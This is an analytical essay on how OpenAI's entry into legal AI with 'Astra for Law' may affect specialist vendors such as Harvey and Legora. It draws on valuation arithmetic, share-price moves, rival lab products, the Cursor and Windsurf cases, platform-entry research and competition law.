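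OpenAI can affect this calculation mainly through the price per user. If competition halved what every customer pays, Harvey's ARR would drop to $200 million, and reaching $1.55 billion would take three years at 100% growth instead of two, or about five years at 50%. At the unverified price of $1,000 per user per month, Harvey would need about 129,000 users to reach $1.55 billion, or 38 deals the size of its deal with Addleshaw Goddard. At half that price, it would need 76 such deals.

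Harvey's newer customers already seem to be smaller, or to start with fewer seats. Average ARR per customer was about $133,000 in September, compared with at least $150,000 in March on the estimates above. Small customers have often invested less in training and workflows, so they could probably switch to ChatGPT more easily.

Ten times ARR is not an especially pessimistic assumption either. Shortly before the launch, Thomson Reuters had a market value of $45.95 billion, according to Weiss Ratings' *Thomson Reuters Corporation (TRI) Down 6.1%*, which was less than eight times its annual revenue. That is only three times Harvey's valuation, although Thomson Reuters' legal division alone had about seven times Harvey's revenue. Thomson Reuters grows much more slowly, which explains much of the difference. If Harvey's growth slows, buyers may start comparing it with publishers like Thomson Reuters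 and offer its shareholders less.

### Funding since the launch

Neither Harvey nor Legora had a new public valuation by 14 October, when LawFuel still put Harvey at $15.5 billion and Legora at $5.6 billion. Investors had agreed to both valuations before Astra for Law existed, so the figures don't measure its effect.

A private company's valuation usually changes only when it sells shares. Harvey's last two rounds were six months apart, so a new valuation is unlikely before the spring. A company whose prospects have worsened can also delay raising money and cut spending instead, in which case articles will keep citing its old valuation long after investors have stopped believing it.

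Legora may provide the first test of how investors respond. In October it was hiring quickly and planned to nearly double its staff by the end of the year, and it has much less revenue than Harvey to cover salaries. If it raises money in 2027, the new investors will have seen OpenAI's product and perhaps its API price. A valuation well below $5.6 billion would be strong evidence that they think Legora's prospects have worsened, though the labs' other legal products could also be responsible.

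Total funding is a poor measure of investors' response to smaller startups because a couple of large rounds can dominate it. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the Legal Tech market* gives some examples from the third quarter of 2025. Blue J, which analyses tax law, raised $122 million, and Eve, which sells AI to claimants' law firms, raised $103 million. OpenLaw, Caseflood.ai, Infinity Loop and Bench IQ raised between $3.2 million and $5.3 million each. Blue J's round added as much to the quarter's total as about 30 of these smaller rounds would have.

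A count of small rounds would therefore be more informative than a total. It is unclear whether small rounds have become rarer since September, and the autumn's announcements wouldn't show this reliably. Many rounds announced in September or October were probably priced before the launch, since more than a month passed between the first report of Harvey's talks and the announcement of its round.

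Job cuts in legal technology are also hard to attribute to Astra for Law. Dina (2026), in *Harvey is raising at $15.5bn, up 40% in five months*, reported in early August that Thomson Reuters was already cutting engineers as it rebuilt its products around AI. A vendor that lays people off this winter may be replacing them with AI, or saving money for reasons unrelated to OpenAI.

### Share prices before the launch

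In February, Anthropic's release of a tool that put Claude into legal workflows set off an $830 billion fall in the value of software and services shares worldwide over six trading days, according to The Financial Express' *Thomson Reuters shares rally after CoCounsel AI tool draws 1 million users* (2026). Shares in Thomson Reuters fell, as did those of two European publishers, Wolters Kluwer and RELX, which owns LexisNexis.

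According to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, investors were worried more about Thomson Reuters' software for automating lawyers' work than about its legal database. The company had been counting on that software for much of its growth. Harvey and Legora sell the same kind of software, and OpenAI targeted that market with Astra for Law in September.

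*Thomson Reuters shares plunge as it defends AI strategy* (Balakrishnan, 2026) reports that the company's shares fell almost another 6% on 5 February, the day it published its quarterly results. Analysts on the results call pressed its chief executive, Steve Hasker, on how he would protect the company. On 24 February the shares jumped more than 11%, their biggest one-day gain since 2009. Thomson Reuters had announced that CoCounsel had reached a million users, and on the same day Anthropic had named Thomson Reuters as a company using its technology. The share price alone doesn't show which piece of news mattered more.

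The recovery didn't last, and by early September at the latest, Thomson Reuters had closed at $99.20, 45.7% below its high of $182.82 a year earlier (Weiss Ratings). The company had lost nearly half its market value before shareholders saw OpenAI's legal product. Part of the loss came from a wider sell-off of software companies, because investors feared AI would badly damage those businesses (Dina).

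Some of the fall in the shares may also reflect the cost of competing in AI, which could lower a publisher's share price even if it kept all its customers. Hasker had told investors to expect more than $200 million of spending on generative AI in 2026. The Logic reports that analysts at the Canadian bank CIBC thought the company's own model might improve its bargaining position with suppliers, but warned that its AI investments would reduce profit margins that were already tighter than investors had expected.

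### Share prices since the launch

News coverage in February focused on falls in share prices, but Reuters' report on the launch of Astra for Law doesn't mention any share moves. This is only weak evidence that investors reacted less strongly, because the article was about the product and was published on the day of the launch.

Later news about the listed companies is mixed. In late September the Swiss bank UBS kept its "buy" rating on RELX, with a target price of 3,600 pence, but acknowledged that investors had two worries about the company (dpa-AFX's *UBS stuft Relx auf 'Buy'* (2026)). On 22 October RELX reported 7% underlying revenue growth for the first nine months of the year and confirmed its full-year forecast (dpa-AFX's *RELX PLC 9-month Underlying Revenue Rises; Confirms FY26 Outlook* (2026)). The growth is reassuring about the damage from AI before September, but it shows very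 little about the effect of Astra for Law, because only the last two weeks of the period came after the launch and RELX earns much of its revenue outside law.

Shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal services to the public and has its own ChatGPT plugin, fell on 5 November (StockStory's *Why LegalZoom (LZ) shares are trading lower today* (2026)). Astra for Law is an unlikely explanation, because it had launched seven weeks earlier and the fall came during the quarterly reporting season for American companies.

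All these share moves are raw figures, so they include the effect of the wider market's move that day. To isolate the effect of a company's own news, analysts subtract the move they would have expected from the market alone. If a share normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market and falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1.5%, the market accounts for 1.8 percentage points of the fall and other factors account for the remaining 2.2.

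The measured effect on a company's share price depends on the market used for comparison. Comparing Thomson Reuters only with other software companies in February would have hidden much of the effect of Anthropic's tool, because their shares were falling for the same reason.

Even the adjusted figure can be mostly noise. Thomson Reuters fell 6.1% to $99.20 on a Tuesday when about half the usual number of shares traded, so a fall of 2% or 3% on launch day would have been weak evidence that the launch affected the price.

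### Expectations and lost customers

A one-day move in a share price also measures only how far the news differed from what investors already expected. Suppose a publisher's shares would be worth $100 if OpenAI stayed out of law and $70 if it entered. Investors who think entry is 60% likely will pay $82, so the shares fall 15% when OpenAI enters. If they had thought entry was 90% likely, they would have paid $73, and the fall would have been only 4%. OpenAI's entry takes $30 off the value of a share in both cases, but the one-day move leaves out the $18 or $27 that the shares had already lost.

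The shares could even rise, from $73 to $76, if OpenAI's product turned out weaker than investors had feared, although OpenAI's entry would still have reduced their value by $24.

OpenAI's legal plans had been public for three months by September, and Anthropic and Google had already launched legal tools, so investors had probably largely priced in the competition. The market could therefore have stayed calm on 17 September even if Astra for Law eventually does serious harm to legal AI startups. A sharp fall wouldn't have meant that customers were leaving, since almost no law firm could use the product that day.

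### Who is betting on the specialists

Some investors publicly predict that specialist startups will keep their customers, but most of these investors own shares in such a startup. Lightspeed and a16z, for example, have stakes in Harvey. They may still be right, and they have probably seen figures that outsiders haven't, such as renewal rates. But they also have a financial incentive to publish only the favourable ones.

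Private investors who think Harvey will lose to OpenAI usually turn the deal down without publishing their reasons. They also have no easy way to bet against a private company, so a few enthusiastic buyers can set Harvey's price. Shareholders who distrust Thomson Reuters, by contrast, can sell, and other traders can profit from a fall by selling borrowed shares. This may explain part of the contrast Dina noticed in August, when investors were selling listed software companies while competing to buy into Harvey.

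The clearest sceptical argument comes from the journalist Dina, who writes that the main risk to Harvey comes from the labs that supply its models, and that its valuation of 44 times revenue leaves little room for setbacks if they put pressure on it. Dina gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that came under pressure when the owner of a model it used changed its terms. Stanciuc is more optimistic and emphasises Harvey's 3,000 paying customers, because law firms are unlikely to keep paying for software they don't use. That is a fair point about the past year, when firms had fewer alternatives.

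Some of Harvey's shareholders are linked to its competitors. Investors in its June 2025 round included the OpenAI Startup Fund and REV, the venture arm of LexisNexis's owner, RELX (Fortune). If Harvey takes customers from LexisNexis, RELX recovers a little of the lost money through its stake. OpenAI's fund loses something if Astra for Law hurts Harvey, but the sums are probably too small to influence either company. Harvey doesn't name either fund among the participants in its September round, though both may still hold their earlier shares.

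Bain Capital Ventures, which backs Legora, argues by contrast in *Investing in Legora* that coming second was an advantage in the American market, because a later company can learn faster and build a better product. In older software markets, the firm writes, customers stayed with the first product because it held their data and workflows. If that tie has weakened enough for Legora to win customers from Harvey, it will also be easier for OpenAI, which entered after both, to win customers from Legora.

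## When a supplier enters its customers' market

OpenAI is one of many companies that have started competing with businesses that depend on them. Management researchers call this platform-owner entry. Amazon has competed with shops that sell through its website, Google with makers of Android apps, and Anthropic with the coding startup Cursor. These cases are useful because they have longer histories than Astra for Law, to which legal AI startups have had less than three months to respond, but none closely matches the legal market.

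### Why a lab would sell to one profession

A lab can earn more from a finished product than from the model inside it. In the earlier invented example, a law firm pays a vendor $200 a month per seat, and the vendor passes $60 of that to the lab. Suppose the lab spends $30 running the model and keeps the other $30. If it sold its own product for $100 a seat with the same running cost, it would keep $70, before paying for salespeople and support. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the leading labs hope products for single industries will make their business revenue grow faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had a particular reason to want that growth in 2026, because both had filed confidentially for stock-market listings by June. Goodman describes law as an important part of their turn towards business customers.

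Labs also want to sell directly to law firms because vendors can switch models so easily. Harvey can move a task from GPT-6 Astra to Claude without the lawyers who use it noticing, which protects it from a price rise. A law firm that has put its playbooks, templates and permissions into ChatGPT would find it much harder to leave. Anthropic's legal plugins encourage this kind of attachment, since each one begins with an interview to collect a team's playbook, escalation chain and house style.

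Labs also need experts, such as lawyers who can tell them what is wrong with a memo. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told reporters that "what looks good in a demo" differs from usable output, and that "you kind of rely on the experts" to get there. When lawyers use Claude or ChatGPT, the lab can hear their complaints directly instead of having them go to Harvey. Mark Pike, an associate general counsel at Anthropic, said the company had based its newer legal tools on attorneys' feedback, and that 20,000 people had signed up for a webinar on using Claude in law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026).

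### Why it might hold back

In the example, the lab keeps $40 more per seat by selling directly than by selling through the vendor, so it gains only if the extra salespeople, support staff and legal sources cost less than that. But if the vendor had been using another lab's model, the lab was earning nothing from that seat and can spend up to $70 on them. When a vendor spreads its work among several labs, each lab therefore has less revenue to lose by competing with it.

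Lawyers who pay hundreds of dollars a month will expect to reach a person when they need help, and providing that support can be expensive even for a company used to selling to offices. When Microsoft released a legal agent for Word in April, customers commented on the announcement that they couldn't find it. One eventually worked out the conditions, partly by asking Microsoft's chatbot. He needed the right preview programme, a full Copilot licence, the desktop version of Word and a particular update schedule, and his firm had to approve Anthropic as a subcontractor for its data. A Microsoft employee thanked him and said the team was looking into it.

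Entering the market also exposes labs to liability, though they can shift much of it to their customers. Microsoft's announcement of the agent, *Word* (Chauhan, 2026), ends with a note that users are "solely responsible" for checking the agent's output before relying on it. Lawyers already have that duty to their clients and the courts, so a firm can hardly object. A disclaimer about wrong answers would protect the supplier much less if its software showed one client's documents to another client's lawyers.

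A large lab would lose little of its revenue if the API customers it competes with left, so that risk is a weak deterrent. If Harvey spent 30% of its $400 million in annual recurring revenue on models, as the vendor in the example did, and bought them all from one lab, it would pay that lab $120 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by the time it announced its Series H funding round, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Losing Harvey would cost a lab of that size about a quarter of 1% of its revenue. The lab has more to fear from the reaction of all its other API customers, who may wonder whether it will enter their markets too.

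A lab may also find the last part of the work too tedious. Zach Posner, co-founder of The LegalTech Fund, told Bloomberg Law that Anthropic might get 80% of the way to becoming a proper legal technology provider, but he doubted that a company serving many professions would give the remaining 20% enough attention. Posner invests in specialists, but Michael Kennedy of Addleshaw Goddard, who doesn't, has made much the same complaint. Even so, a product that is 80% as good can take sales from specialists if a law firm already pays for it. Kennedy acknowledged that the labs' legal tools make it harder to justify buying a legal AI platform.

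### Four entries in eight months

OpenAI was the last of four large technology companies to launch a legal product in 2026:

| Company | Launch | What it offers lawyers | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 January; much expanded on 12 May | One legal plugin, then 12 more and over 20 connectors | Users of Claude Cowork |
| Microsoft | 30 April | An agent in Word that reviews and marks up contracts | Preview customers, in the US only until mid-June |
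| Google | 25 August | Legal skills, connectors and partners' agents | Preview customers, including four named law firms |
| OpenAI | 17 September | A legal configuration, an index of US law and 26 partner plugins | Selected firms; since November, any Enterprise customer on request |

Anthropic's first attempt was modest. Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* describes it as one of 11 open-source plugins for different business functions. It could review contracts, track compliance and sort incoming confidentiality agreements by how much attention they needed. It still set off the fall in software shares described earlier. On 24 February Anthropic announced partnerships with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) interpreted the announcement as a signal to investors that Anthropic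 would work alongside existing software.

The May release covered far more of lawyers' work than February's, and LawSites' *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) calls it "the main event." Nine of the 12 plugins each handle a practice area, such as employment, privacy or litigation. The corporate plugin, for example, works through a data room, drafts disclosure schedules and board consents, and keeps the closing checklist. Its data room work includes the job of checking 200 supply contracts before an acquisition. Two other plugins are for law students and legal clinics, and the last finds skills that other users have built.

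Anthropic also treated developers differently from OpenAI. On the day of the release, it let software companies run its commercial, corporate, litigation and product plugins through its API. A startup could therefore build on Anthropic's legal workflows in May, whereas OpenAI gave Harvey and Legora only a promise in September. The plugins are also open source, so a rival can read how Anthropic approaches a contract review and copy the good parts.

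Microsoft's agent only reviews contracts, and it works in Word, where lawyers already do that. It compares a contract with the firm's playbook, clause by clause, and proposes changes as tracked edits. Language models don't edit Word files well directly, because contracts contain hidden numbering, formatting and earlier revisions. Microsoft therefore converts the document into a structured form and applies the edits with fixed rules, instead of having the model write every revision. This keeps the other side's earlier changes separate from the new ones. Specialists in contract markup, such as Pincites and Spellbook, sell much the same service.

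Artificial Lawyer's *Microsoft Launches Its Own Legal Agent For Word* reports that a team from Robin AI, a legal startup, was apparently integral to building the agent. Microsoft has been slow to release it widely. It extended the preview to other countries in June and renamed the product Copilot for Legal, but its notice to customers' administrators (Microsoft, 2026) still gave no date for general release when it was updated in October.

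Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal is the closest product to OpenAI's. Google Cloud (2026) announced skills for drafting briefs, verifying citations and answering people's requests to see the data a company holds about them. It named Cleary, Freshfields, Weil and Williams & Connolly as launch customers. Google said the product would automatically inherit a firm's ethical walls through connectors to its document system, while OpenAI had yet to settle its approach three weeks later. Google made this claim in a press release for a preview, so its walls may need just as much work in practice. The connectors include LexisNexis, which isn't among OpenAI's known partners, so LexisNexis is evidently willing to work with at least one lab.

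### Separating Astra from its rivals

The same vendors appear in nearly all of these products. Most of the well-known vendors that connect to both ChatGPT and Claude, including iManage and Everlaw, also connect to Gemini. Harvey has connectors for Claude and Gemini and buys models from OpenAI. Cloud Wars also lists Legora among the tools in Google's product. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel assistant uses Claude, and Claude can call CoCounsel.

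Some law firms also work directly with more than one AI lab. Freshfields, for example, has partnerships with both Anthropic and Google. Even Microsoft's agent seems to depend on a rival lab, if a customer was right that firms had to approve Anthropic before using the agent.

Suppose a law firm renews Harvey in January 2027 for 50 lawyers instead of 100. The firm got Claude Cowork in May, started trying the agent in Word in July, and asked for Astra for Law in November. The partners may not know which of these led to the cut. Any one of them might have been enough. If so, the firm would have cut the same 50 seats even if OpenAI had never launched a legal product, and Astra for Law would have had no separate effect on the contract, although it was good enough to replace half of it.

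A law firm negotiating price with Legora can cite Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as alternatives, and Legora has to justify its price against all three. OpenAI's entry probably adds less to the firm's bargaining power than Anthropic's did in January, because each additional alternative helps the firm less.

Harvey more than doubled its customers between March and September, while Anthropic expanded its tools and Microsoft and Google launched theirs. These products didn't stop Harvey from growing, but nobody knows how much faster it might have grown without them.

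One way to isolate Astra's effect is to compare renewals across countries, because OpenAI launched the product for American law and American firms first. If Legora's renewals weakened in New York next year but held up in Stockholm and Sydney, Astra for Law would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because American firms had Microsoft's agent about six weeks before everyone else and may adopt new tools faster. It would also require renewal figures that only the vendors have.

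### OpenAI's product for banks

A week before Astra for Law, OpenAI launched a similar product for finance. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT, designed with Morgan Stanley and the advisory firm Evercore, for research, financial models and client presentations. As with Astra for Law, customers need OpenAI's approval, and developers can still build competing products on its API. Turley said OpenAI hoped it would be "the one product" large banks would ever need.

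The most important difference for legal vendors is the data. OpenAI built its legal index largely from free public sources, but for bankers it included commercial data from providers such as PitchBook, Crunchbase and LSEG News. OpenAI stores and indexes this data itself, and banks can use it without signing separate contracts. OpenAI also plans to train its models to find and interpret the data. If it made a similar deal with a legal publisher, it could add the treatises and editorial notes that Astra for Law lacks. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have a strong reason to refuse because they sell their own assistants, but a smaller publisher might accept.

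OpenAI also told banks that they could enforce information barriers by creating several workspaces. That may suit a bank that wants to keep its research analysts apart from its dealmakers. It would work poorly for a law firm with thousands of matters, where a lawyer may be allowed to see only some of a client's files.

The finance product makes it less likely that OpenAI chose law because of anything Harvey or Legora did. Google launched legal and financial products on the same day in August, and Anthropic had offered a version of Claude for financial analysis since July 2025. Legora's expansion into audit and tax therefore probably won't let it avoid competing with the labs for long.

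### Windsurf and Cursor

Coding startups have competed with their own model suppliers for longer than any other AI companies. Windsurf and Cursor made editors in which programmers could ask a model to write or change code, and both relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude.

In June 2025, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was also short of computing power. Windsurf had to find capacity from other suppliers, steer users towards Google's Gemini, and let those who wanted Claude use their own Anthropic accounts.

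OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf collapsed in July. Google hired Mohan and licensed Windsurf's technology, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of the business and announced that Claude was available again. Anthropic had withheld its models from a vendor, but the circumstances were unusual because its main competitor was about to own that vendor. Neither Harvey nor Legora is in that position, though a vendor that sold itself to one lab would have to expect the others to react.

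Cursor's case is closer to theirs. Four MIT students founded its parent company in 2022 and launched the editor in March 2023. By the end of 2025, it had passed $1 billion in annual revenue after growing tenfold in under a year. In its early days, Cursor supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee cited in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, 鲍's history of the company on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

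Anthropic then launched Claude Code, its own coding tool. Before the launch, its executives had privately assured Cursor's leaders that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial effort. The tool reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of its public launch in mid-2025 and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group. That was about $500 million more than Cursor's annualized revenue. Programmers began announcing on social media that they had cancelled Cursor and moved to Claude Code.

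If the employee's figure is roughly right, a customer responsible for nearly half of a lab's revenue could not deter the lab from competing with it. The customer's share may have been much smaller by the time Claude Code came out. Even so, Harvey can hardly expect its own spending to restrain OpenAI. Private assurances also gave very little protection, though OpenAI's promise to share its legal configuration with API customers is at least public.

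Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent staff meeting on 5 January 2026 and said the company had to train its own models. Its engineers built those models, called Composer, on Kimi, the family of open-weight models that Harvey later used for Tenet. Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May, and that Kimi is only a small part of the final product. A Cursor engineer said programmers liked the model's price and speed. 钛媒体's Chinese commentary *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* ("Cursor reached $60 billion and still couldn't escape the model makers") says Cursor has repaired its once dismal gross margin.

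Cursor kept growing, and its annualized revenue reached a reported $2.7 billion by June, about 35% more than in February. In July, however, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* that Cursor's higher prices were driving business customers to Anthropic's tool. Other companies were leaving both tools for open-source harnesses and cutting their coding bills by up to 97%. Legal AI vendors face a similar threat from open-source platforms such as MikeOSS, though law firms have far fewer programmers to run them.

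By then, Cursor had given up its chance to stay independent by agreeing in April that Elon Musk's SpaceX could buy it for $60 billion. If SpaceX decided against the purchase, it would owe Cursor a $10 billion fee and computing power worth the same amount. Musk said that Grok, his companies' AI model, had improved markedly after training on large amounts of Cursor data. By November, Cursor's home page listed Grok among its models, so the two businesses have evidently been combining their products.

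Cursor's investors did very well, even though a supplier was supposed to have crushed the company. The agreed price was 22 times Cursor's June revenue, or about 30 times its February revenue. At those ratios, Harvey, with revenue of $400 million, would be worth $9 billion to $12 billion. That is a lot for a company founded in 2022, but less than the $15.5 billion at which its latest investors valued it.

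Cursor had also started moving into the labs' markets. PYMNTS's *Cursor Prepares Workplace Agent to Challenge Claude Cowork* (2026) relayed a July report that Cursor was developing a general agent for office work. If Cursor launches it, law firms will have another general product to consider alongside Harvey.

Coding is probably a harsher market than law for a specialist vendor. Programmers can switch tools within a day, while a large law firm may take a year to decide. The labs also employ thousands of programmers who test Claude Code and its rivals in their daily work, and a computer can check the code by running it. The labs have to recruit lawyers to test legal tools. On the other hand, Cursor had far more revenue than Harvey to defend itself with, and it still ended up tied to a company with its own model.

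### Amazon's sellers and Android's developers

Researchers have measured entry by platform owners most carefully in online shopping and mobile apps. Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, studied Amazon, which runs a marketplace for other sellers and sells goods itself. They recorded about 164,000 products that only outside sellers offered. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling about 3% of them, or nearly 5,000. It tended to choose popular, well-rated products and to avoid those whose sales took sellers more effort to grow.

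When Amazon began selling products that other sellers already offered on its site, demand for those products rose and their shipping costs fell, so shoppers gained. The affected sellers then did less to expand on Amazon.

Law fits this pattern of entry quite well. Harvey had shown that large firms would pay for AI, and OpenAI entered once the market was clearly valuable. This complicates any comparison of the market before and after OpenAI's entry, because a market that attracts a platform owner would probably have grown anyway. The finding about effort is mildly encouraging for vendors that do tedious work, such as maintaining ethical walls and foreign legal sources.

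But Amazon often sold the same item as an outside seller, on the same page, to a shopper who didn't care which of them shipped it. A law firm that replaces Harvey with ChatGPT has to retrain its lawyers and rebuild its workflows. Amazon also controls the sellers' access to shoppers, whereas Harvey finds its own customers and buys only the model from OpenAI. The research companies with plugins in ChatGPT are much more like Amazon's sellers. Counsel Stack, for example, needs ChatGPT users to find it, and OpenAI offers a similar search on the same screen.

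In *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, Wen Wen and Feng Zhu (2019) studied how Android developers responded when Google seemed likely to release a competing app. They compared threatened apps with apps that Google left alone, using updates to measure innovation. Developers cut innovation on the threatened apps by about 5% and raised prices by about 2%. After Google entered, developers cut innovation and raised prices further. They also moved their effort to new apps and to older ones that Google didn't threaten.

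A developer may raise prices just before a much larger competitor enters its market, because it expects to lose its casual users anyway and can charge the loyal ones a little more while they stay.

Legal AI vendors also had months of warning. Legora's move into audit and tax resembles the developers' shift to safer products, though it may have other causes. Harvey instead expanded its product, adding case law, connectors and its own model in the months before Astra for Law. Harvey has enough money to respond very differently from a developer with one flashlight app, but a small legal startup with one drafting tool may be in a position closer to the developer's.

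*Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer et al., 2018) found a more encouraging result on the same platform. The study used the 2015 launch of Google Photos as a natural experiment and followed 6,620 apps over time. Photography apps became 9.6% more likely to receive a major update than similar apps in markets Google hadn't entered. The evidence suggested that this was due more to extra attention from consumers than to developers trying to keep up with Google. Larger developers with a wider range of apps gained the most.

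There are signs of similar attention in law. Goodman reports that by June, Claude for Legal, Legora and Harvey were among the five most-searched products on Legaltech Hub, a directory of legal software. A managing partner who reads about Anthropic or OpenAI may well ask Harvey for a demonstration too. This would help the best-known vendors most, as Google Photos helped the larger developers.

However, people can keep four free photo apps on a phone, while a law firm has to pay for every seat. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader bought licenses for both Harvey and Legora, but few firms have the budget to do the same. The study also measured updates rather than revenue, so the developers may have been working harder without earning more.

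The main difference between the legal market and these three cases is that a legal AI vendor can change its supplier and keep its customers. A seller that leaves Amazon loses Amazon's shoppers, and a developer that leaves Android for the iPhone loses its Android users. If OpenAI treated Harvey badly, Harvey could send its work to Claude, Gemini or its own Tenet, and its 3,000 customers would still use Harvey. OpenAI therefore has much less power over Harvey than Google has over an Android developer.

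Harvey can switch model suppliers, but a law firm can still choose a lab's own product over Harvey's. Cursor could also switch suppliers, and customers still moved to Claude Code.

### When competition law applies

A company may generally compete with its own customers and favour its own product. Competition law restrains it mainly when it has so much power over a market that those customers have no alternative supplier. Harvey can use other companies' models, which would make a case against OpenAI difficult.

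American antitrust law is especially permissive toward suppliers that compete with their customers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that, with narrow exceptions, even a monopolist has no duty to help its rivals. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), it rejected a claim by internet providers that a telephone company had squeezed their profits by charging them a high wholesale price while selling its own service at a low retail price. The Court reasoned that because the company had no antitrust duty to supply the providers, it had no duty to set prices that left them a profit.

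European law is stricter with dominant companies. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own shopping service in search results while demoting competitors, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. European courts also treat a margin squeeze as an abuse. The usual test is whether the dominant company could profit at its own retail price if it paid the wholesale price it charges rivals.

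In the invented example, the lab charges vendors $60 a seat for the model. If it sold its own product for $100 and spent $50 a seat on sales, support and legal sources, it would lose $10 a seat if it also had to pay the $60, and so fail the test. If it spent $35, it would pass. OpenAI could face such a complaint in Europe only if it were dominant in the supply of suitable models, which is hard to argue while vendors can also buy from Anthropic and Google. An investigation would also have to wait until the legal configuration has a price and has launched in Europe.

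The EU's Digital Markets Act doesn't require regulators to prove dominance case by case. It bars designated "gatekeepers" from ranking their own services above competitors' and from using business customers' private data to compete with them. Both rules would help a vendor with a plugin in ChatGPT, but they apply only to the specific services for which the Commission has designated a company as a gatekeeper. The list of eligible service types, which legislators completed shortly before ChatGPT appeared, includes search engines and virtual assistants but has no category for AI models. ChatGPT would be easier to fit into one of the listed categories than the API that Harvey and Legora use.
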